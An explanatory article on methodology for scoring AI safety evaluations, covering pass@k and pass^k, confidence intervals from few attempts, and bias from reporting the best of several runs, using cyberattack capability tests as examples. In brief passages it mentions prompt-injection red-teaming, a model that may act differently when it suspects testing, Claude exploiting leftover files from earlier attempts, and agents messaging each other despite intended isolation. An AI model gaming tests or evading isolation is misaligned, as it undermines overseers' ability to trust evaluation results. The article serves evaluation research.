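# Which attempts and settings should count in AI safety evaluations

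## The choices behind one reported score

Safety evaluations test what harm an AI model could help cause, how well its safeguards resist misuse, and how it behaves when it has a chance to break the rules during a task. Developers run them before releasing a model and publish many of the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. A language model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators usually let it try each task several times. They then have to turn the successes and failures into a single score, and there is often more than one correct way to do that.

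The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, on a set of simulated cyberattacks called CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios and had an average success rate of 59%. A headline writer could accurately report either that Astra can carry out nine of the ten attacks or that it fails about four times in ten.

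Each scenario takes a lot of work to build. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the firm studies a real incident, extracts the attacker's decisions, and recreates the situation in a new simulated network with working services, monitoring tools and simulated employees whom the model may try to deceive. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to prevent models from memorising them.

The 9 of 10 is the number of scenarios Astra solved at least once in however many tries Irregular allowed. The 59% is an estimate of how often a single try succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. If the ten scenarios carry equal weight, the nine that Astra solved must have an average success rate of about 66%. Astra could have reached that average by solving each of the nine about two times in three, or by solving five every time and the other four less than one time in four. The count also depends on the number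 of tries per scenario, which Irregular did not publish. More tries can raise the count but never lower it, while they have no tendency to raise the average success rate.

Which measure matters most depends on the attacker. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes criminals who target many systems, can retry cheaply and need only one success. If 1% of attempts work and each costs $1, they can expect to spend about $100 for a success, so an attack can be affordable even when its success rate sounds negligible. For a state-backed team inside one closely watched network, the chance of success in the first few tries matters more, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the route for good.

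The choice of measure also changes how much Astra seems to improve on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of scenarios solved rose from 6 to 9, while the average success rate more than doubled, from 27% to 59%. Sol's count also varies slightly between reports. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that it solved 7 of 11 scenarios.

| Model | Solved at least once | Average success rate |
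|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Irregular's earlier report | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as the comparison for Astra | 6 of 10 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% |

Irregular did not explain the difference between the first two rows. Dropping a single scenario that Sol had sometimes solved would account for it. The difference is small here, but it comes from a choice about which tasks to count, and the benchmark kept the same name.

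### Three kinds of test

CyScenarioBench is a dangerous-capability evaluation. It measures what a model could do for a determined attacker, so the evaluators try to remove whatever would hold the model back, a process called elicitation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, aims to approximate everything a real adversary could extract, using the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Success is strong evidence of ability, provided the model did not cheat, but failure is much weaker evidence because a better set-up might have worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound.

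A safeguard test, or red-teaming, instead measures how well a model's protections work. Testers play the attacker and try to get past the refusals that a developer trains into the model and the filters and monitors around it, so each successful attempt counts against the developer. In one test of Astra, Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in such attacks, planted malicious instructions in material that the model would read while working, and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would hijack it.

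Tests of a model's own conduct need no attacker. Evaluators give the model an ordinary task with an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. For instance, OpenAI gave Astra some extremely hard hacking problems and placed easier, forbidden targets nearby to see whether the model would go after those instead. Such tests measure a tendency, which may change with small details of the setting or if the model suspects it is being tested. Evaluators agree less on how to run these tests than on how to run other kinds. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives detailed advice on capability tests, safeguard tests and comparisons between models, but leaves conduct tests for later work.

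Developers run all three kinds of test themselves and bring in outsiders for some of them. Irregular covers cyberattacks, the nonprofit SecureBio covers biology, and governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the most active of these. Later accounts of a result can easily leave out which kind of test produced it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into a well-secured simulated network every time they completed the exercise. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is about capability. A member of the public using the released product would face those safeguards.

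### From a result to a risk rating

OpenAI's framework has two ratings for dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

A rating starts with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores that suggest the model may have reached a given level. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has reached the level, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming or a study by outsiders. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations. Although the thresholds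 are set in advance, the people judging the model consider all the evidence, and the framework lets them give a score more or less weight once they have seen it.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra's early results were strong enough that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it immediately tightened its internal controls. By September 1, after more benchmarks and expert-led tests against real software, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. The additional testing was needed because "cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has shown".

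### One task from prompt to score

A reported score is built from single attempts at single tasks. A common cyber task is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the "flag" is a secret string of text hidden inside a target system. Producing the string shows that the model has broken in. Cybench, a public collection of 40 such challenges from professional competitions, includes a description, starter files and a program that checks the answer for each one. The prompt can be very plain. One that the Stanford AIMS Lab reproduces begins by telling the model that it is trying to obtain a flag.

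A language model on its own can only write text, so it needs a harness, the software that connects it to the task. The harness delivers the prompt, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the output so the model can decide on its next step. This may go on for hundreds of turns. A good harness also condenses the earlier work when the record grows too long for the model to hold, and lets the model retry actions that failed. These features can determine the result. OpenAI's playbook describes how a model may finish a long task in a harness that tracks its progress but never finish it in a simpler one.

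The model eventually submits a flag or runs out of budget, the limit on what it may use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* lists the usual limits: turns, time, money, and tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). When AISI raised its token limit from 10 million to 50 million, models solved about 8% of its tasks for the first time. An evaluator using the lower limit would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

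The checking program then marks the flag right or wrong, which completes one attempt, a single try by the model at one task. The evaluator resets the target before the next attempt, which the model starts with no memory of the last. A run is one pass through a whole set of tasks, with one or more attempts at each. (Irregular and AISI often write "run" for a single attempt.) The configuration is everything the evaluator holds fixed during a run: the prompt, the harness, the budget, the amount of reasoning the model may do, the active safeguards, and the model version.

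Evaluators have to choose which version of a model to test, because the name on a system card can cover several. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and these can perform differently. According to a news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later snapshot in 6 of 10. The later one may well be stronger, although two sets of ten attempts can differ by that much through luck. Developers also train helpful-only models, which comply with harmful requests that the public version would refuse. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do will often prefer the helpful-only version, because the checking program finds no flag whether a model refuses the task or is unable to do it.

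After the last attempt, evaluators still have to decide how to combine the results into one score. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, the documentation for a ready-made set of hacking tests, shows that an overlooked setting can change how this is done. By default, the software makes ten attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If a user changes the number of attempts but forgets to change a second setting, the software reports the average instead. This gives a lower score for the same attempts, unless the attempts at each task either all succeeded or all failed.

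### What a developer gains from each result

A company selling a model wants the highest score it can defend. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) opened with the model's perfect marks on three difficult benchmarks, the kind of coverage a seller wants. A large budget, an excellent harness and a generous counting rule all help produce a high score.

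On a dangerous-capability test, the same choices produce an alarming result, which can lead a company to delay or restrict its model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), work to defend against attacks. A company that wanted to avoid such consequences could test a model that refuses, in a basic harness and on a small budget, and truthfully report a low average. On a safeguard test, it could get a similarly reassuring result by hiring a weak attacker.

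A developer can also benefit from a high danger rating, because it implies that the model is powerful, and a restricted release can make the developer look responsible. OpenAI presented the launch of its first Critical model as the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout with Anthropic's earlier restriction of Mythos and described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. It also mentioned a Pentagon ban on Mythos, so a reputation for dangerous power can hurt a developer too.

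None of this is evidence that OpenAI or Irregular chose a figure to suit themselves, and both published the count as well as the average. But readers cannot correct for a developer's interest by adjusting every score in the same direction, because the direction of any bias depends on what the developer wanted from that test.

### Claim, attempts, timing

The evidence needed from a score depends on the claim it is meant to support. Irregular's results bear differently on three claims: that Astra can carry out attacks of this kind, that an attacker could rely on Astra to do so, and that Astra is better at them than Sol. The first needs only one genuine success, the second needs a success rate, and the third needs the same tasks and comparable conditions for both models. A claim that a model cannot do something is harder to support than any of these, because the evidence consists entirely of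 failures.

Once the claim is clear, evaluators can ask which attempts bear on it. They have to decide how to treat an attempt in which the model refused, found the flag by a shortcut, or ran out of tokens while still making progress. They also have to decide whether to include results from an older snapshot or a weaker harness in the total.

It also matters when the evaluator chose which score to emphasize. Irregular's report on Sol gave the count of solved scenarios in its summary of key outcomes and the average later. Its report on Astra gave the average in the summary and the count further down. The switch is reasonable because a count already at 9 of 10 has almost no room to show further progress. That reason is equally good whether Irregular thought of it before the test or after seeing the scores, but without a dated plan, an outsider can't tell which happened.

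## One success, the average, or success every time

Irregular's count of solved scenarios and its average success rate are measures that have standard names. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in the set. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. All three are equal when k is 1, but pass@k and pass^k quickly diverge as k grows. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) succeeds on 75% of attempts. With three attempts, the chance that all succeed is 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%.

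Pass@1 suits a user with one try, such as an intruder in a closely watched network or a programmer who will use whatever code comes back first. Pass@k suits an attacker who can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k because a programmer with a set of tests can generate many programs and keep one that passes. Irregular's 9 of 10 is also a pass@k result, but k, the number of tries per scenario, is unpublished.

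Pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts, suits a system that must never fail. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly for one customer after another. A safeguard also has to succeed every time. Its chance of stopping all k attacks is one minus the attackers' chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that independently stops 99% of attacks has a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row.

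### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Pass@5 is the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues point out that measuring it with only five attempts per task can give results that vary a lot from one test to the next. They instead made 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems and used the results to estimate how often a smaller number of attempts would include a success.

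Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Now pick k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) different sets of k to pick, of which C(n−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The chance of picking at least one success, and the chance of picking nothing else, are therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The evaluator calculates these for each task and averages them over the tasks. Both formulas need at least k attempts per task.

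If two of ten attempts succeed, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Only one of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contains both successes, so pass^2 is 1/45, or 0.02.

These estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test they average out to the true value. Any k of the n attempts are a real sample of k attempts, so each set gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of what k attempts achieve. Averaging over every possible set reduces the noise without adding bias.

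Calculating pass@k and pass^k directly from the measured success rate, instead of by counting, understates pass@k and overstates pass^k on average. With the measured rate of 20%, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67, for pass@5 and 0.2^2, or 0.04, for pass^2. The shortcut overstates pass^2 on average because an overestimate of the rate raises its square more than an equal underestimate lowers it. If the true rate is 20%, the true pass^2 is 4%, but the shortcut applied to ten attempts averages 5.6%.

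The unbiased estimate of pass^k is also awkward because it equals zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. A model that succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts gets a pass^20 of zero. For this reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, reports the shortcut for pass^k. The shortcut tends to make the agents look somewhat more reliable than they are.

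The best settings for an evaluation can also depend on k. A model's temperature setting controls how much its answers vary between attempts. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, because a hundred nearly identical answers are little better than one. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for a single attempt may therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from a hundred.

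### Why an average cannot be extrapolated

Many reports give only pass@1. Readers cannot work out from this what a persistent attacker could do unless they also know how the success rate varies between tasks.

Suppose a test has two tasks, and the model succeeds at one 50% of the time and at the other 1% of the time. In ten attempts, it almost always solves the first task but solves the second only 9.6% of the time, so pass@10 is 55%. If the model succeeded at both tasks at the average rate of 25.5%, pass@10 would be 1 − 0.745^10, or 95%. The actual figure is lower because later attempts add little on the easy task, which the model has usually solved by then, and ten attempts are usually too few for the hard one.

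Real test sets have at least this much variation. Chen and colleagues show three of their problems, which one model solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of single attempts. If attempts are independent, those rates imply the following:

| One attempt | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | under 0.1% |

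Extrapolating from the average also makes a model look less consistent than it is. On τ-bench, the 2024 model gpt-4o completed about 61% of retail customer-service tasks in a single attempt. If every task had a 61% success rate, the model would complete about 2% of them in all eight attempts. The figure Yao and colleagues measured was about 25%, because the model completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

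For any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. If it is 10% after some number of attempts, it is 1% after twice as many. Researchers were puzzled that the average over many tasks often followed a power law instead, with each doubling of attempts dividing the remaining failures by a fixed factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that both can be true when tasks vary in difficulty and the set contains enough very hard ones.

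Suppose a large set of tasks has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average share still unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k over all success rates p, which equals 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. A single task with a 50% success rate would have only a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after 10 attempts. The unsolved share of the whole set falls more slowly because the easy tasks are solved early, and those left after k attempts mostly have success rates of around 1/k or lower. How fast the share falls depends on how many such tasks there are.

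Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general version. If the number of tasks with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, then the negative logarithm of pass@k falls in proportion to k^(−b) for large k. At that point it almost equals the share of tasks still unsolved. Under mild conditions the converse also holds. They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that earlier researchers had used to attack commercial models. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially, even where the average followed a power law. The exception was a small model, Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Attackers had got past its refusals on every request within their budget, so it had no group of very hard cases.

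The tasks that matter most to a safety evaluator at large k are hard to measure directly. In 100 attempts, a task with a success rate of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look the same as an impossible one. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the distribution of success rates across tasks and use it to predict results at larger k. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested a similar method by predicting the results of 60 attempts per task from only five. Their method was much more accurate than using each task's measured rate directly. However, its 95% intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide on a set of 30 tasks, and they still recommend the direct estimators when there are at least k attempts per task. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions, so its accuracy on cyberattacks is unknown.

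### How much ten attempts can show

Long tasks are expensive, so evaluators often make few attempts at them. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The dig.watch article *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 of 10 from AISI's earlier evaluation of the model. AISI's later page does not explain the change, but the uncertainty in either figure is much larger than the difference between them.

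For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate were 3%, two or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 56%, two or fewer would be equally rare. So GPT-5.5 might complete the attack anywhere from about once in 40 attempts to more than half the time.

The usual formula for error bars, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly on samples this small. Here p is the measured success rate and n is the number of attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the interval can extend below zero, and that it has zero width when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. An evaluator using the formula after ten failures in ten attempts would report a success rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty.

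| Successes in 10 attempts | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 2 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

The Wilson interval is an approximation that works well on small samples. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it, or a Bayesian interval, to the exact one, which they consider wider than necessary. Another popular method, the bootstrap, repeatedly redraws samples from the recorded results and measures how much the average varies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares the methods on samples of 15 pass-or-fail results. Nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 69% of the time in its main comparison and 86% on data from real evaluations, while Wilson intervals did so 96% of the time in both.

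Having hundreds of tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, using three models and two harnesses. The pass@1 for the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A two-point lead based on one run of each model is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better.

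More attempts at a task give a more precise estimate of a model's success rate on that task, but a claim about attacks of that kind also needs more tasks. A hundred attempts at The Last Ones would show fairly precisely how often GPT-5.5 completes it, but would add little about how the model would do on other networks. If evaluators treat 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence about cyberattacks in general, their error bars will be too narrow.

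### When every attempt fails

Astra solved none of the "Elite" challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of tests on real software and hardware. How reassuring this is depends heavily on the number of attempts.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with the result at the conventional 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The exact intervals in the table have slightly higher upper limits because they allow for error on both sides. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warn against concluding that the drug is harmless.

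If all 10 attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26%. The limit falls to 3% after 100 failures and 1% after 300. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Suppose an attacker makes n attempts, the same number as the evaluator. If the success rate is at the upper limit, there is a 5% chance that all n attempts fail, so the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success, whether n is 10 or 10,000. Without other evidence, no number of failures can rule out a success in the same number of further attempts.

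The 95% is the worst case compatible with the evidence, not a forecast. A forecast needs an assumption about how likely each success rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, ten failures would leave a 48% chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts. An evaluator with good reason to think the task was beyond the model would put the chance much lower, but mostly because of that earlier reason rather than the ten failures.

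An evaluator can use the same formula to plan how many attempts to run. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of succeeding within a given number of tries, the evaluator needs about 28 times that many attempts, all of them failures. For an attacker who makes 15 tries, that is more than 400 attempts. Running that many may be impractical for a long simulated attack, in which case the evaluator can claim only that the model's success rate is below a stated limit.

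For a system that must never fail, the same calculation applies with successes and failures swapped. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### What a success costs

Irregular estimates the expected cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. If ten attempts cost $80 each and two succeed, a success costs $400. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators consider reporting this figure alongside the success rate.

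The estimated cost per success is as uncertain as the success rate used to calculate it. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the exact interval for the success rate is 3% to 56%. That means roughly 2 to 40 attempts per success, or about $140 to $3,200 at $80 per attempt. If every attempt fails, the evaluator can give only a lower limit on the cost. Ten failures at the same price suggest that a success costs at least about $310.

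Evaluators should also calculate the cost per success separately for each task. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task it solves half the time and 100 at a task it solves 1% of the time. At $1 per attempt, that is $200 for about 51 successes. The pooled cost is about $4 per success, but the harder task costs about $100 per success and may be the one that matters.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the total resources used must include not only computing but also failed attempts, the effort of recovering from them, and the work of reviewing the results. Reviewing can be the largest part if someone has to inspect a hundred plausible answers to find the right one.

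### When the user cannot recognise a success

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, whether or not the user could identify which one. Identifying it is often easy in a cyberattack, because a stolen password either opens the account or does not. A novice who asks for help with a laboratory procedure may have no way to tell the one correct set of instructions from 99 flawed ones without trying them.

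Chen and colleagues found that one of their models solved 37.7% of the programming problems with a single attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and a set of tests to identify a working program. Most of that gain depended on the tests. When the researchers had to choose one of the 100 programs without testing it, and picked the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, the model solved 44.5%.

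Taking the most common answer does not solve the problem either. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,000 answers per mathematics problem. On many problems, the correct answer appeared, but too rarely for a majority vote to select it.

When a user relies on a check that sometimes accepts wrong answers, retrying makes it more likely that an answer will pass, but not that the answer that passes is correct. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct, and the check accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it will accept 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones. A user who keeps trying until an answer passes will therefore end up with a correct one only 17% of the time.

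Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this effect in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They let models retry programming problems until a program passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. When the researchers penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

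Pass@k is a reasonable measure of danger when an attacker can reliably tell which attempts succeeded. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on how useful the model is to the attacker. An evaluator who reports pass@k should explain how a real attacker would recognise a success.

### When attempts are not independent

All of these calculations assume that one attempt has no effect on another, and that nothing else makes several attempts succeed or fail together. Resetting the target before each attempt helps, but the reset has to be complete. Anthropic describes cases in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier attempts. If later attempts can build on leftover files like these, ten attempts can amount to one long attempt with ten times the budget.

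A shared fault can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time when a server is working properly and never when it is overloaded, and the server is overloaded on half of all days. The average success rate is 40%, so pass@10 would be 99% if the attempts were independent. But if all ten attempts take place on the same day, pass@10 is 50%, because they all fail when the server is overloaded. The chance that all ten succeed is about 5%, compared with about 0.01% if they were independent.

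The arithmetic is the same as for tasks of different difficulty, with days in place of tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result and suggests using it as a check. If repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail more often than expected from the task's average success rate, the evaluator should look for a shared cause before treating the attempts as independent.

Isolation can also fail during a test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating exchanged messages with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. When agents share what they learn, an evaluator cannot count each one as an independent attempt. A success by any of them is better described as one success by the group, with the group's combined budget.

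Real attackers can also learn from each failure and change their approach, so pass@k from independent attempts may understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. To measure this, an evaluator can let the model keep notes between tries and count the whole sequence as one attempt.

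## Reporting the best of several runs

Evaluators use "best-of-n" for two things. In one, the model makes n attempts at a task and the evaluator keeps the best. A user who can recognise a success can do the same, and pass@k measures the result. In the other, the evaluator runs the whole set of tasks in n configurations, perhaps with different prompts or harnesses, and reports the run with the highest total score. Part of that score is luck, so a user who adopts the winning configuration should expect a lower score.

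Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 50 tasks in a single attempt, whichever of 20 prompts the evaluator uses. The evaluator runs every task once with each prompt. On average, the model solves about 99% of the tasks at least once, and its best single run solves about 31%. If the evaluator runs the winning prompt again, the model solves about 20% on average, as it would with any of the other prompts.

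### How much of the winning score is luck

Each run in this example has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, and the lowest is equally far below it. That puts the best run at about 31% and the worst at about 9% (an exact calculation gives 31% and 10%). Each run is an unbiased measurement, but choosing one after seeing the scores introduces bias.

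When some configurations really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for separating the real part from luck. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve (1.87 when n is 20), and h² the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. The winner's expected lead over the average configuration is σκ, of which h²σκ is real and (1 − h²)σκ is luck. If the true success rates of the 20 prompts had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the same as the measurement error, half of the lead would be real. The winner would score about 35% and have a true rate of about 27%.

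Evaluators normally give every configuration the same tasks, which reduces the bias from reporting the best run. Some tasks are easy with any prompt and others are out of reach, so the scores tend to rise and fall together, and the highest is less far above the rest. If the scores have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 20 equally good prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the best run would score about 27% instead of 31%. If the model solved the same ten tasks whatever the prompt, every run would score exactly 20%, and reporting the best one would introduce no bias.

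Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias on public leaderboards, which compare different models. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models on each one, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. This method preserves the correlation between models. After scaling the result to the full number of tasks, they estimated that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. Scores near the bottom tend to be too low for the same reason.

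On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the estimated bias was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than that. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it is larger for a safety test with a few dozen tasks than for a benchmark with 500.

### Crossing a threshold by luck

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 30% or more on the 50 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 20% will reach that threshold in about 6% of single runs. The table shows how the chance that the best score reaches the threshold rises as the developer tries more configurations, assuming that all are equally good and their errors are independent.

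| Configurations tried | Expected best score | Expected worst score | Chance that the best reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 5 | 27% | 14% | 27% |
| 20 | 31% | 10% | 71% |
| 100 | 35% | 7% | over 99% |

A developer who wants a low figure can exploit the same effect by reporting the lowest of several runs. If the model's true rate is 40%, a single run falls below the 30% threshold only about 5% of the time, but the lowest of 20 runs does so about 67% of the time. A team can also select results unintentionally, by looking for faults in its harness only after a surprising score and rerunning the test until the score seems reasonable. Medical trials have a similar problem called outcome switching, in which researchers emphasize a different measure from the one they planned to use.

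Readers who see only the final score cannot tell which row of the table it belongs to. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers gave very little information about why the developers had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had tested the model on others. The number of configurations tried matters as much as the number of benchmarks, and an evaluator can disclose it without revealing anything dangerous about the tasks.

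### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

Machine-learning researchers have a standard remedy, which is to choose the configuration on one set of tasks and measure it on another:

1. Before testing begins, divide the tasks at random into development tasks and held-out tasks.
2. Try out prompts, harnesses and other settings on the development tasks only, and keep a record of every configuration.
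3. Choose the best configuration and freeze it.
4. Run it once on the held-out tasks. Report that score, whatever it is, with the number of configurations tried and how the winner was chosen.

The luck that helped the winning prompt on the development tasks does not carry over to the held-out tasks. In the example, the best prompt would score 31% on 50 development tasks but average 20% on the held-out tasks. If one prompt really were better than the rest, it would keep its advantage on the held-out tasks.

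The single run in step 4 can include several attempts per task. Evaluators must not look at the held-out score, return to tuning, and then reuse the same tasks, because the held-out tasks have then become development tasks and a fair score requires new ones. The rule also covers choosing among snapshots of a model, because picking the snapshot with the best score selects for luck, just as picking the prompt with the best score does.

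Many safety tests have too few tasks to use some for choosing a configuration and others for scoring it. If Irregular split the ten scenarios on which it compared Astra and Sol in half, only five would be left for the final score, and solving one more would raise that score by 20 percentage points. Evaluators can avoid splitting the tasks by making fresh attempts at the same ones with the winning configuration. This removes the luck of individual attempts, but the configuration may also have won because it suits those particular tasks. A prompt that happens to mention a tool needed in three of the ten scenarios will do well on those three every time, but may not help on a new scenario.

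Evaluators can also tune on more plentiful tasks, such as public capture-the-flag challenges, and save the scarce ones for scoring. But a harness tuned on short challenges may perform poorly on a long attack, and the test would then understate what the model can do.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) get more out of a limited pool of tasks by splitting it many times. They first finish tuning on separate tasks and freeze a shortlist of configurations. In each split, they use one part of the pool to set each configuration's weight and the other part to get the scores for the weighted average. They then average the results over all the splits. A task can be used to set weights in one split and to score in another, but never for both in the same split.

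In one paper's tests on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the winning configuration's own score could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. The statistical guarantees for the paper's method depend on a large pool of tasks, so it is unlikely to help with a test of ten scenarios. An evaluator with so few tasks can still publish every configuration's score and state how many configurations the highest was chosen from.

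### Showing what more searching buys

A single score also doesn't show how much effort went into finding the configuration. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed instead plotting the expected best score against the number of configurations tried. They designed the method for training settings in language-processing models, but it works equally well for prompts and harnesses, provided the evaluator draws them at random from a defined set of options.

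If five configurations score 12%, 16%, 20%, 22% and 30%, an evaluator who tried only one would get 20% on average. The expected best of two is the average of the higher score in each of the ten possible pairs.

| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 20% | 24.2% | 26.6% | 28.4% | 30% |

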